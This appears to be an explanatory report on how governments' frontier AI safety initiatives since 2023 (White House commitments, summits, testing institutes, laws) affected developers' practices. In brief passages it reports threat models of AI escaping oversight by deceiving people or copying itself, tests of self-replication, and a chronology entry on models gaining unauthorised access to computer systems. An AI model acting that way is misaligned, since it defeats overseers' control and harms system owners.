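# Government initiatives on frontier AI safety since 2023 and their effect on developers' practices

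## What did governments want AI developers to change in 2023?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A handful of companies, called developers, train these models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Until 2023, developers decided largely on their own how to test a model for dangerous abilities and whether to release it. Since then, governments have asked developers for safety pledges, invited them to international summits, founded institutes that test their models, commissioned scientific reports and begun to write laws.

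Governments asked AI developers for fairly modest changes in 2023. In July the White House obtained promises from seven companies. As Ee and O'Brien explain in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, the companies agreed to have people inside and outside the firm test their models for biological and cyber risks, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to share more of what they learned. The British government wanted much the same, plus access for its own testers. Neither government asked developers to stop training larger models, although the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, had called for a six-month pause in an open letter in March.

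### The risks

Developers train a model to predict the next word across a vast quantity of text, tune its behaviour, and then test it to find out what it can do, because they do not program its abilities directly. The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI*, published in October 2023, raised the concern that users frequently found abilities the developer's own tests had missed.

One fear was that models would help people build biological or chemical weapons. The officials wrote that a model could give an attacker tailored scientific knowledge and laboratory instructions. They conceded that studies had not yet compared this help with an ordinary web search, so nobody knew how much a model added. Anthropic had somewhat better evidence. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) described more than 150 hours of work in which biosecurity experts tried to draw dangerous information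 out of the company's model, with the public product's monitoring switched off. The model sometimes answered at expert level, though in most areas it seldom did. Anthropic judged the danger small at the time but thought it could become real in two to three years. The company understandably kept the details confidential, so outsiders could not check the estimate.

Criminals were already using AI to write convincing scam messages, and models had helped people create computer viruses that change to avoid detection. Models in 2023 still made too many mistakes to help cyberattackers much, but the UK government expected that to change.

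Loss of control was the most disputed risk. People could gradually hand decisions to AI systems and find they cannot easily take them back, or a system could act to increase its own influence. No model in 2023 could copy itself across the internet and keep itself running unaided, and governments knew they were acting mainly on forecasts. Many experts thought the scenario very unlikely, and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, told the public not to lose sleep over it. But as Sunak argued in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), the consequences would be grave, and the developers themselves were warning about them. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a statement that May which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

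### Why governments did not leave it to the companies

The economic argument is that a developer that releases a dangerous model, like a polluter, bears only part of the harm and so has too little reason to prevent it. Competition makes this worse, because a company that holds a model back for more testing may fall behind one that does not. The UK government added that safety testing was "ad-hoc", with no established standards for even a conscientious company to meet.

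The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a British government team that later became the AI Safety Institute, also wanted a neutral third party to develop the tests so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". Sunak repeated the phrase and argued that only governments could properly assess threats to national security.

The British government had little expertise in frontier AI. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived as chair of its AI taskforce in June 2023, he found one frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak concluded that Britain should learn to test models before regulating them, and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not fully understand. The European Union, by contrast, was already drafting a law to regulate AI.

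Some of the companies wanted governments involved. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the heads of the same three developers met Sunak in May 2023 and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Anthropic says it advocated for the White House promises as well as joining them. So if a developer changed its conduct after a government request, that alone is weak evidence that the request caused the change.

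### What developers already did in mid-2023

Judging the effect of these initiatives requires a baseline. Three practices matter most. In outside red-teaming, people from beyond the company attack a model to expose its flaws. In a system card, the developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a policy that commits the developer in advance to particular tests and responses.

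OpenAI already had the first two. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and worked with more than 50 of them, in fields ranging from chemistry and nuclear risk to education, before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether the model could replicate itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI published a system card with the model. It had released a similar document in 2022 on the risks of its image generator DALL-E 2, which *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) cites.

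The arrangement had limits, some of which OpenAI acknowledged. It chose the experts itself, and they came mostly from English-speaking, Western countries. They worked on early versions of GPT-4 and on versions with unfinished safeguards.

Anthropic's record was similar. It had paid crowdworkers to attack its models for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), and it says in *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* that it began giving outside researchers selective access that same year. ARC's evaluations team tested Claude as well as GPT-4. The biosecurity project ran through the first half of 2023, and in July Anthropic published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, with Claude 2.

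Meta reported its own exercise that month in *Llama 2* (2023). More than 350 people took part, including employees, contract workers and outside vendors. Meta counted how many prompts per person per hour drew a response that broke its rules. For its smallest model, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attack and retraining.

The other companies that made promises to the White House are harder to assess. The best comparison is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scored ten developers that October on what they disclosed. On risks, Meta and OpenAI each scored 57%, Google and Anthropic 29%, and Amazon and Inflection zero. On safeguards against those risks, the same pairs scored 60%, 40% and 20%. The index did not cover Microsoft. A company with a low score published little, but it may have tested more than it disclosed.

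No developer had a safety framework at the start of 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the non-profit METR, dates the first one, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, to September 2023. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic, for example, committed to pause training larger models, or delay their release, if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before governments made frameworks the subject of a summit pledge in May 2024.

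The baseline therefore varies widely by practice. The leading developers had begun outside testing and system cards before governments asked for them. Frameworks did not yet exist anywhere, so their spread is easier to measure, though not necessarily easier to explain.

### Five instruments

Company pledges are public promises to a government with no legal penalty for breaking them. They can still change what companies do, because a specific promise gives journalists, staff and rivals something to hold the company to, and if competitors make the same promise together, each loses less by keeping it. Ee and O'Brien thought official backing for the White House pledges might also ease fears that companies would break competition law by sharing safety information. They found it unclear whether the pledges would help bring about regulation or hinder it.

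Summits can influence developers' conduct mostly indirectly, through the pledges, institutes and reports that come out of them. A meeting of ministers and chief executives gives everyone a deadline and an audience, and companies that would otherwise put off a decision may want something to announce.

Testing institutes can influence developers' practices most directly. Government staff try to defeat a model's safeguards or measure its dangerous abilities, then tell the developer what they found so that it can fix problems before release. They may also draw on classified knowledge that the company lacks. But where no law compels access, the developer decides what the institute sees and when. In September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce could report only that leading companies had "committed to" giving it deep access.

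The UK government recorded that countries at the first summit had agreed to build a common, evidence-based understanding of the risks, and the *International AI Safety Report* came out of that summit. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which makes no policy recommendations. Such a report could change what a developer does only by persuading the developer, or officials who then put pressure on the developer, that a risk is real. Any such influence is slow and very hard to trace.

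Laws impose a duty and usually a penalty for breaching it, so a company can't drop a legally required practice as easily as a voluntary one when it becomes inconvenient. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", which its drafters first defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A Californian law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. Developers may also change their practices before a law takes effect, either to prepare for it or in the hope of avoiding a stricter rule. Even so, Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary.

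### Announced, carried out, caused

Outside testing before release shows why it helps to ask separately whether a company announced a practice, whether it carried the practice out, and whether government was the reason.

Sunak closed the November 2023 summit by declaring a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies. City A.M.'s *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak* quotes his promise that they would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". The announcement shows that the parties wanted the public to expect such tests, but not whether any took place.

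Showing that a company carried out the practice requires more specific evidence: who tested which version, how much access they had, and what the developer did about the results. Ee and O'Brien noted that the White House promises did not specify whether outsiders would see a model just before release or only an earlier version that might change again. Public records provide some of this evidence. METR's page *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer, and all 12 concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The list does not separate tests before release from later ones.

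Cause is the hardest of the three to establish. Sunak said in October 2023 that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, although his own Frontier AI Taskforce had reported seven weeks earlier that ARC's team had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic before release. He may have meant that outsiders tested only when a developer invited them, which was true and a fair complaint. OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts eleven months before developers made their promises to the White House, so those promises cannot explain why it started.

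Publication dates can also be misleading about why a developer did something. Anthropic described its biosecurity testing five days after the White House announcement and cited the new promises in the post, but it had already been doing the work for six months. The company may have expected governments to ask for such testing, or it may have had its own reasons.

A government initiative's effect is the difference between what developers did and what they would have done without it. A government institute's tests, for example, affect a developer only by leading it to fix problems that its own staff and hired experts would have missed. Other outsiders also exert pressure. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asked developers to report directly to its researchers, and without any government request, the companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of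 16.6 of the 100 indicators.

### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 with a system card |
| March 2023 | The UK publishes a white paper that leaves AI to existing regulators |
| June 2023 | Sunak announces an international AI safety summit |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| 26 July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launch the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body |
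| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the most powerful models to report training runs and safety tests |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The UK hosts the first summit, at Bletchley Park |
| November 2023 | The UK turns its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the US announces an institute of its own |
| March 2024 | The European Parliament passes the AI Act |
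| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise safety frameworks at the Seoul summit |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| January 2025 | Experts publish the first full *International AI Safety Report* |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order |
| February 2025 | France hosts the Paris summit |
| February 2025 | The UK renames its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) |
| June 2025 | The US renames its institute CAISI |
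| July 2025 | The EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose models |
| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models begin to apply |
| September 2025 | California enacts Senate Bill 53 |
| January 2026 | Senate Bill 53 takes effect |
| February 2026 | Experts publish the second *International AI Safety Report* |
| February 2026 | India hosts the New Delhi summit |
| 2026 | The US renames CAISI as CAISSI |
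| 30 July 2026 | Anthropic reports three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems |
| August 2026 | The European Commission gains power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models |
| 22 September 2026 | METR publishes an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic |

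## Did companies keep their 2023 promises to the White House?

Sixteen companies eventually signed the 2023 White House commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found public evidence that, by the end of 2024, the average signatory had done about half of what it promised. The best-known developers did much better. It is harder to establish whether signing changed any company's behavior.

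### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the voluntary commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024. Not all of these companies train frontier models; Palantir, for instance, mainly sells data software.

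The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the eight promises in just three pages. Only some are concrete enough for an outsider to check.

| Commitment | Most concrete part | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models inside and outside the company | Use independent experts for every major release; cover weapons, cyber abilities, tool use, self-replication and bias | Partly: companies promised to publish their procedures but set no minimum amount of testing |
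| 2. Share information on risks with companies and governments | Join a forum for shared safety standards | Membership, yes; what members share, no |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Limit access to staff who need it; run a programme to detect insider threats | Rarely: the promise is specific, but the evidence sits inside the company |
| 4. Reward outsiders who find flaws | Offer bounties or prizes, or add AI to an existing bounty programme | Yes, though a very narrow bounty would qualify |
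| 5. Help people recognise AI-made audio and images | Add watermarks or data on origin; offer a detection tool | Yes, though there is no deadline |
| 6. Report publicly on models | Publish safety evaluations, limitations, social risks and adversarial test results for each significant release | Yes |
| 7. Prioritise research on social risks | None: companies "commit generally" to aims such as protecting children | No |
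| 8. Use AI on society's greatest challenges | Support education and training | Barely |

The third and seventh commitments are hard to check for different reasons. The third, on model weights, is quite precise, but only an insider can tell whether a company keeps it. The seventh is vaguely worded, so a company that commits "generally" to protecting children has arguably kept its word if it does anything for them.

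The scope was narrow too. The July promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then released. Companies therefore promised little about the products they were already selling. Wang and colleagues point out that in September the White House changed the threshold to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. That made more sense for companies unlikely ever to overtake GPT-4.

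The companies also did not say what they would do about a bad test result. Ee and O'Brien noted in 2023 that the promises did not require senior managers to see red-team findings before approving a release, and did not explain how a company should decide whether to let anyone download its weights. A developer could find a dangerous ability, publish the finding and release the model anyway, arguably without breaking any promise. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, has a coding category for promises that tie an action to a test result, but none of the eight White House commitments would fit it.

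### What Executive Order 14110 added

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers also had to report the results of their red-team tests and how they protected the model's weights.

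Under the voluntary commitments, a company could decide for itself whether officials heard about a dangerous result. The order took that choice away for the largest models. But the reports went to the government and not to the public, and a developer that reported a bad result could still release the model. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that OpenAI had failed to meet its reporting commitments under the order and had published too little for anyone to judge, as Miller (2024) recounts in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*

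Much of the order assigned tasks to federal agencies. The White House announced that by July 2024 they had finished every task due within 270 days. For example, the US AI Safety Institute had drafted guidelines on preventing misuse of powerful models, and the Department of Energy had expanded its facilities for testing models for risks to infrastructure and national security. These government actions do not show that developers changed anything.

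President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The voluntary commitments stayed in place, since the companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations covered the same issues. But as Trump prepared to return to office, FedScoop found only a handful of companies commenting publicly on whether they were sticking to them. Six companies signed a separate White House accord in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

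### How the sixteen companies scored

The White House set up no way to monitor the promises, so reviewers had to search company websites or ask the companies. Emails released by the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, include a December 2024 request to Amazon's press office for a statement on the company's progress. Anthropic made reviewing easier by publishing a page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each.

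Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to check. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the text. They gathered what each company had published up to 31 December 2024, including research papers, model cards, blog posts and product policies. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship. A company earned a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

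The companies' average score was 52% according to the journal abstract and 53.3% according to the results section. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). No other company scored above 53%. Apple, which had signed only five months earlier, scored 13%.

| Commitment | Average of 16 companies | OpenAI's points |
|---|---|---|
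| Red-teaming | 35% | 3 of 3 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 4 of 4 |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 2 of 3 |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 34% | 2 of 2 |
| Watermarking and origin data | 92% | 4 of 4 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 5 of 7 |
| Research on social risks | 55% | 3 of 4 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 2 of 3 |

OpenAI's 25 points show how the rubric works. In the system card for o1, its flagship model at the time, the company described testing by its own staff and outside experts across all the risks listed in the first commitment, which earned all three red-teaming points. It had also described a secure environment for its model weights and a system to control access to them, but it lost a point because the scorers found no evidence of a programme to detect insider threats.

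OpenAI lost two more points on public reporting. The system card covers a number of safety problems, but the scorers wanted a fuller account of what the model does badly. The company's usage policies list forbidden uses without saying what the model is suitable for. OpenAI lost another point because it had a safety committee but, as far as the scorers could tell, no trust and safety team with real authority.

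No company earned the last missing point, which was for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. Another team might well have awarded the point for this, but the scorers withheld it because the companies had described the fund as teaching people what AI can do, without mentioning AI's limits or effects.

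Companies scored very low on securing model weights, averaging 17% according to the abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper and 23% according to its results. The figures differ because the abstract's average includes Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, while the detailed scores give it full marks by default. The researchers did not think Palantir developed frontier models, so they considered it to have no such weights to protect.

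### What the scores can and cannot measure

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company scores zero for a promise it keeps without telling anyone, and that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. They defend the scoring because the companies made these promises in public and say they support transparency. They also think companies could probably disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

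The first commitment also required companies to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures. Together, the two commitments account for ten of the 30 indicators, and on those ten, a company that discloses nothing has broken its promise. The average score on them works out to about 56%, barely higher than the overall average, so undisclosed compliance can't explain most of the shortfall. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. But only five published safety evaluations that covered severe dangers such as help with weapons, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered every risk on the list.

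On the other 20 indicators, a company's silence is weaker evidence of what it does. A company has good reason not to disclose how it guards its weights, because the details could help a thief. Secrecy may explain much of the low score for weight security, although at least one company did disclose each of the three practices. Secrecy cannot explain the low score for bounties, because a bounty attracts researchers only if they know about it. Eight companies earned no points for bounties.

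The method is also generous on watermarking, where fourteen companies got full marks, many of them only because they make no audio or images. Inflection's total of 37% includes four such points. Without them, its score would be 7 out of 26, or 27%. The eight companies that do make audio or images averaged 84% on watermarking, still the best result for any commitment.

The researchers also left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They gave a company credit for a helpful step even if it also did something that worked against that step. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

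The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the answers. People answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. A fair amount of the scoring therefore depended on judgement, so a gap of one or two points between companies means little.

### What journalists found

Several journalists had already reviewed the promises in 2024. Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, she found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, public reporting and rewards for finding flaws. The later scores broadly agree, although the red-teaming score is worse, at 35%, mainly because the later signatories did badly. The seven companies Heikkilä contacted average 57%.

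Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, also from 2024, is more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bounty programmes that excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. He said OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models. Wang and colleagues nevertheless gave OpenAI both points for its bounties. The company may have widened the programme in the meantime, or the scorers may have read its terms more generously.

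The two reviews agree on self-replication. Stein-Perlman said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, though the commitments explicitly mention this. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber abilities, which might be a precursor to self-replication.

Transformer also repeated an allegation from the *Washington Post* that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week. A whistleblower said staff "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". None of the 30 indicators would detect this, because they cover who tested a model and for which risks, but not whether the company left itself time to act on what it found.

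In November 2024, all of the first signatories except Inflection gave details to MLex, a regulatory news service, and said they tested their latest systems internally and externally before release, Miller reports. Amazon and Microsoft still got no point for outside red-teaming when scored on the evidence available a month later, because neither had published a clear account of it. The companies may have been telling the truth even if the scorers were right that nobody outside could confirm it.

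Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said that September that companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a model card or transparency report with each major new system. This was largely true of the leading developers, but the contents of their reports varied. Amazon, Google and Meta all described adversarial testing of their flagship models without giving the results, although the sixth commitment specifically called for them.

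### Did signing change anything?

Wang and colleagues scored each company once, after it had signed, and did not score any companies that had not signed, so their scores cannot show what the promises changed. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic earned full marks for red-teaming, but both had been working with outside testers before July 2023.

A better test would apply the same rubric to what the companies had published by June 2023, and to similar companies that never signed, on both dates. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is not a substitute, because its first scores came three months after the promises and it uses different criteria. The researchers suggest that companies report on their progress six months after making such commitments, partly so the public can see whether they did anything they would not have done anyway.

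The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the July group's extra two months explain little of the gap. The researchers suspect that the promises already suited the first group's business better. If so, the first companies to sign were the ones that had the least to change. The six top scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has published guidance on how to meet voluntary commitments. That guidance may have helped them, or the companies that cared most may have been the ones that joined.

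Some practices did begin soon after the promises. Miller reports that in late 2023 Microsoft started attaching data on origin to images made with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Google extended its existing bounty programme to generative AI the same year, and said this acted on its commitment to safe and secure AI. The timing is consistent with the promises having prompted both changes, and Google's statement supports that in its case. But both companies might have acted anyway, since Google had its own reasons to want flaws in its products found, and Microsoft had already helped to found the coalition behind the main standard for labelling images.

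Government made the clearest difference where it gave companies a way to keep a promise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, both by agreeing to give the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. They could not have signed such agreements before the institute existed. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a standards forum through the institute's consortium, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that any of them shared confidential information there.

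## What did the summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi produce?

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, none of which produced a binding rule. For the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, developers published safety policies and promised to let governments test models before release and to write safety frameworks. Outsiders can hold developers to these policies and promises. Bletchley also led to a regular scientific report on AI risks. In Paris and New Delhi, governments focused mostly on access, investment and adoption, and asked developers to do very little about severe risks.

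| Summit | Governments that signed | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | To support independent testing of their next models |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | To publish safety frameworks before the next summit |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or UK | Nothing new on safety in the summit statement |
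| New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations, including the US and China | To share data on how people use AI, and to evaluate models in more languages |

### The policies Britain asked for

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. They did so on 27 October, five days before it opened. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government's official list of responses also includes Inflection, which was added late. This is the earliest clear case of frontier developers publishing documents because a government asked them to.

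On the same day, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of good practice in nine areas. Six came from the July promises to the White House. The other three were monitoring for misuse, checks on training data, and "responsible capability scaling".

Capability scaling was the most demanding item on the British list, because it in effect asked each developer for a safety framework. Officials wanted thresholds precise enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. They also suggested that developers tell governments when that happened, and again before releasing the model. The White House promises did not specify what a company should do about a bad test result, and this item tried to address that.

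The list was voluntary, however. Officials called it a point of reference and left developers to judge which practices suited them. Some of it came from developers themselves, since the government had collected practices that companies already used, along with ideas from academics and campaigners.

### How reviewers graded the answers

*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, appeared within four days. It came from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge. For the review, 15 researchers compared six companies' answers with the 42 practices on the government's list. A company got two points for a practice it met, one for a practice it might have met and none for one it did not meet, so the maximum was 84. At least two people checked every score.

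| Company | Score | Grade | Where it lost most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Training data: it wrote only about users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Capability scaling: it was still preparing a policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Capability scaling: it referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Capability scaling: it had not yet published its policy |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Information sharing: it mentioned neither model cards nor outside audits |
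| Meta | 48% | F | Security of model weights and monitoring for misuse |

The three companies with a C lost points mainly because they had no finished scaling policy. Only Anthropic had published one. Meta, by contrast, let people download its model weights, and a company that does this cannot monitor how people use the model or withdraw it later. Its low score therefore reflects a disagreement about open release as well as gaps in its answers.

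None of the six developers followed the practice of inviting outsiders to assess their training data, or the practice of preparing to withdraw a model quickly if people misused it in the worst ways. All six followed the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers took as a sign that officials had worded it too loosely.

Nate Soares and Matthew Gray judged the same answers more harshly in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that wants an indefinite halt to progress towards AI smarter than people. Soares thought none of the policies came close to adequate. He and Gray ranked them by their own view of what safety requires, not by the government's list, yet they also put Amazon fifth and Meta last. They rated OpenAI well above Microsoft and Google DeepMind,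 whereas the Leverhulme group rated the three almost equally. The bottom of the ranking is therefore fairly robust, but the middle depends on what the reviewer values.

Both reviews graded what companies wrote, and Gray complained that the companies often gave him little to assess. One company's maximum reward for reporting a flaw was $15,000 and another's was $20,000, and he could not tell whether the difference mattered. Soares wanted governments to appoint independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each company was creating, so that nobody had to rely on the company's word.

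The British request almost certainly caused the publications, since seven companies are unlikely to have answered the same nine headings before the same summit by coincidence. The publications are much weaker evidence that any company changed its conduct, because most of the answers described work already under way. The most likely exception is capability scaling. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both said publicly that they were preparing policies, which made the plans more awkward to drop, and both had published a policy before the Seoul summit seven months later. But OpenAI had already announced a team to write its policy, so the request may have added only a little pressure.

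### Bletchley Park and the promise to test

About 150 people came to Bletchley Park, including ministers, company leaders, academics and campaigners. The countries that signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for preventing it. They agreed to study the risks together and to write their own policies in response, but set no deadlines and imposed no duties. Ritchie and colleagues consider the declaration the first major international one on AI safety that both the United States and China signed.

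A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and nine companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one. The governments planned to build up their own ability to test models, and the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. China did not attend that session or join the agreement, according to the Inquirer's *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*.

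Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) pointed out that nobody had specified which models governments would test, or when. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four developers that had agreed to open their models to the British institute had not yet given it pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), some participants proposed going much further by turning voluntary commitments into law, making developers prove a model was safe before releasing it, and letting governments test models early in training. The participants agreed to discuss these ideas again in Korea and France.

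Others objected to the guest list and the agenda. Axios reported that executives of medium-sized technology companies were frustrated that the organisers had invited only the companies with the largest models. Campaign groups that attended asked governments to prioritise regulating harms people already faced.

### Seoul and the missing thresholds

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit. Leaders met online on the first day and ministers met in Seoul on the second, as set out in the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to link their testing institutes in a network. China signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement, although the UK government lists a Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai, among the sixteen companies.

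The ministers at Seoul were more specific about danger than anyone had been at Bletchley. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces their statement, which lists two abilities that could make a model's risks severe: giving meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and escaping human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

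The statement that governments signed in Paris nine months later contains no thresholds for unacceptable risk. If governments had agreed on thresholds, developers could no longer have chosen their own definitions of such a risk.

### Paris

France called its meeting an "action" summit and invited participants from more than 100 countries, with India as co-host. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories' priorities were wider access to AI, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. They launched a platform to support AI in the public interest and, for the first time at such a summit, discussed AI's energy use. On severe risks, they commended the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and "note[d]" the voluntary commitments made there, but did not ask developers about their progress on those commitments.

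The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and that the new administration wanted pro-growth policies. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) also reports his warning that American AI must not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". The British government complained that the text was not clear enough about global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security.

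Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was not convinced by Britain's explanation. He told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. A spokesperson denied that Britain was following Washington, and the government signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. But a trade body for British AI businesses welcomed the decision partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with the Americans, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

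The statement placed no duties on developers, so neither refusal released them from any. But further demands became less likely, because the United States, home to most of the leading developers, had told them in front of the other governments that it would put growth ahead of safety.

### New Delhi

India held the fourth summit a year later. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports that it drew hundreds of thousands of people and representatives of more than 100 countries, and describes a decisive shift in focus from AI's hazards to spreading its benefits. Fortune (2026) credited the summit with a $200 billion boost in its headline, but found that it produced few binding commitments.

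This time the United States and China both signed, although TIME reported that China was all but absent from the meeting, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year. The signatories called for secure and trustworthy AI and endorsed several voluntary projects, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

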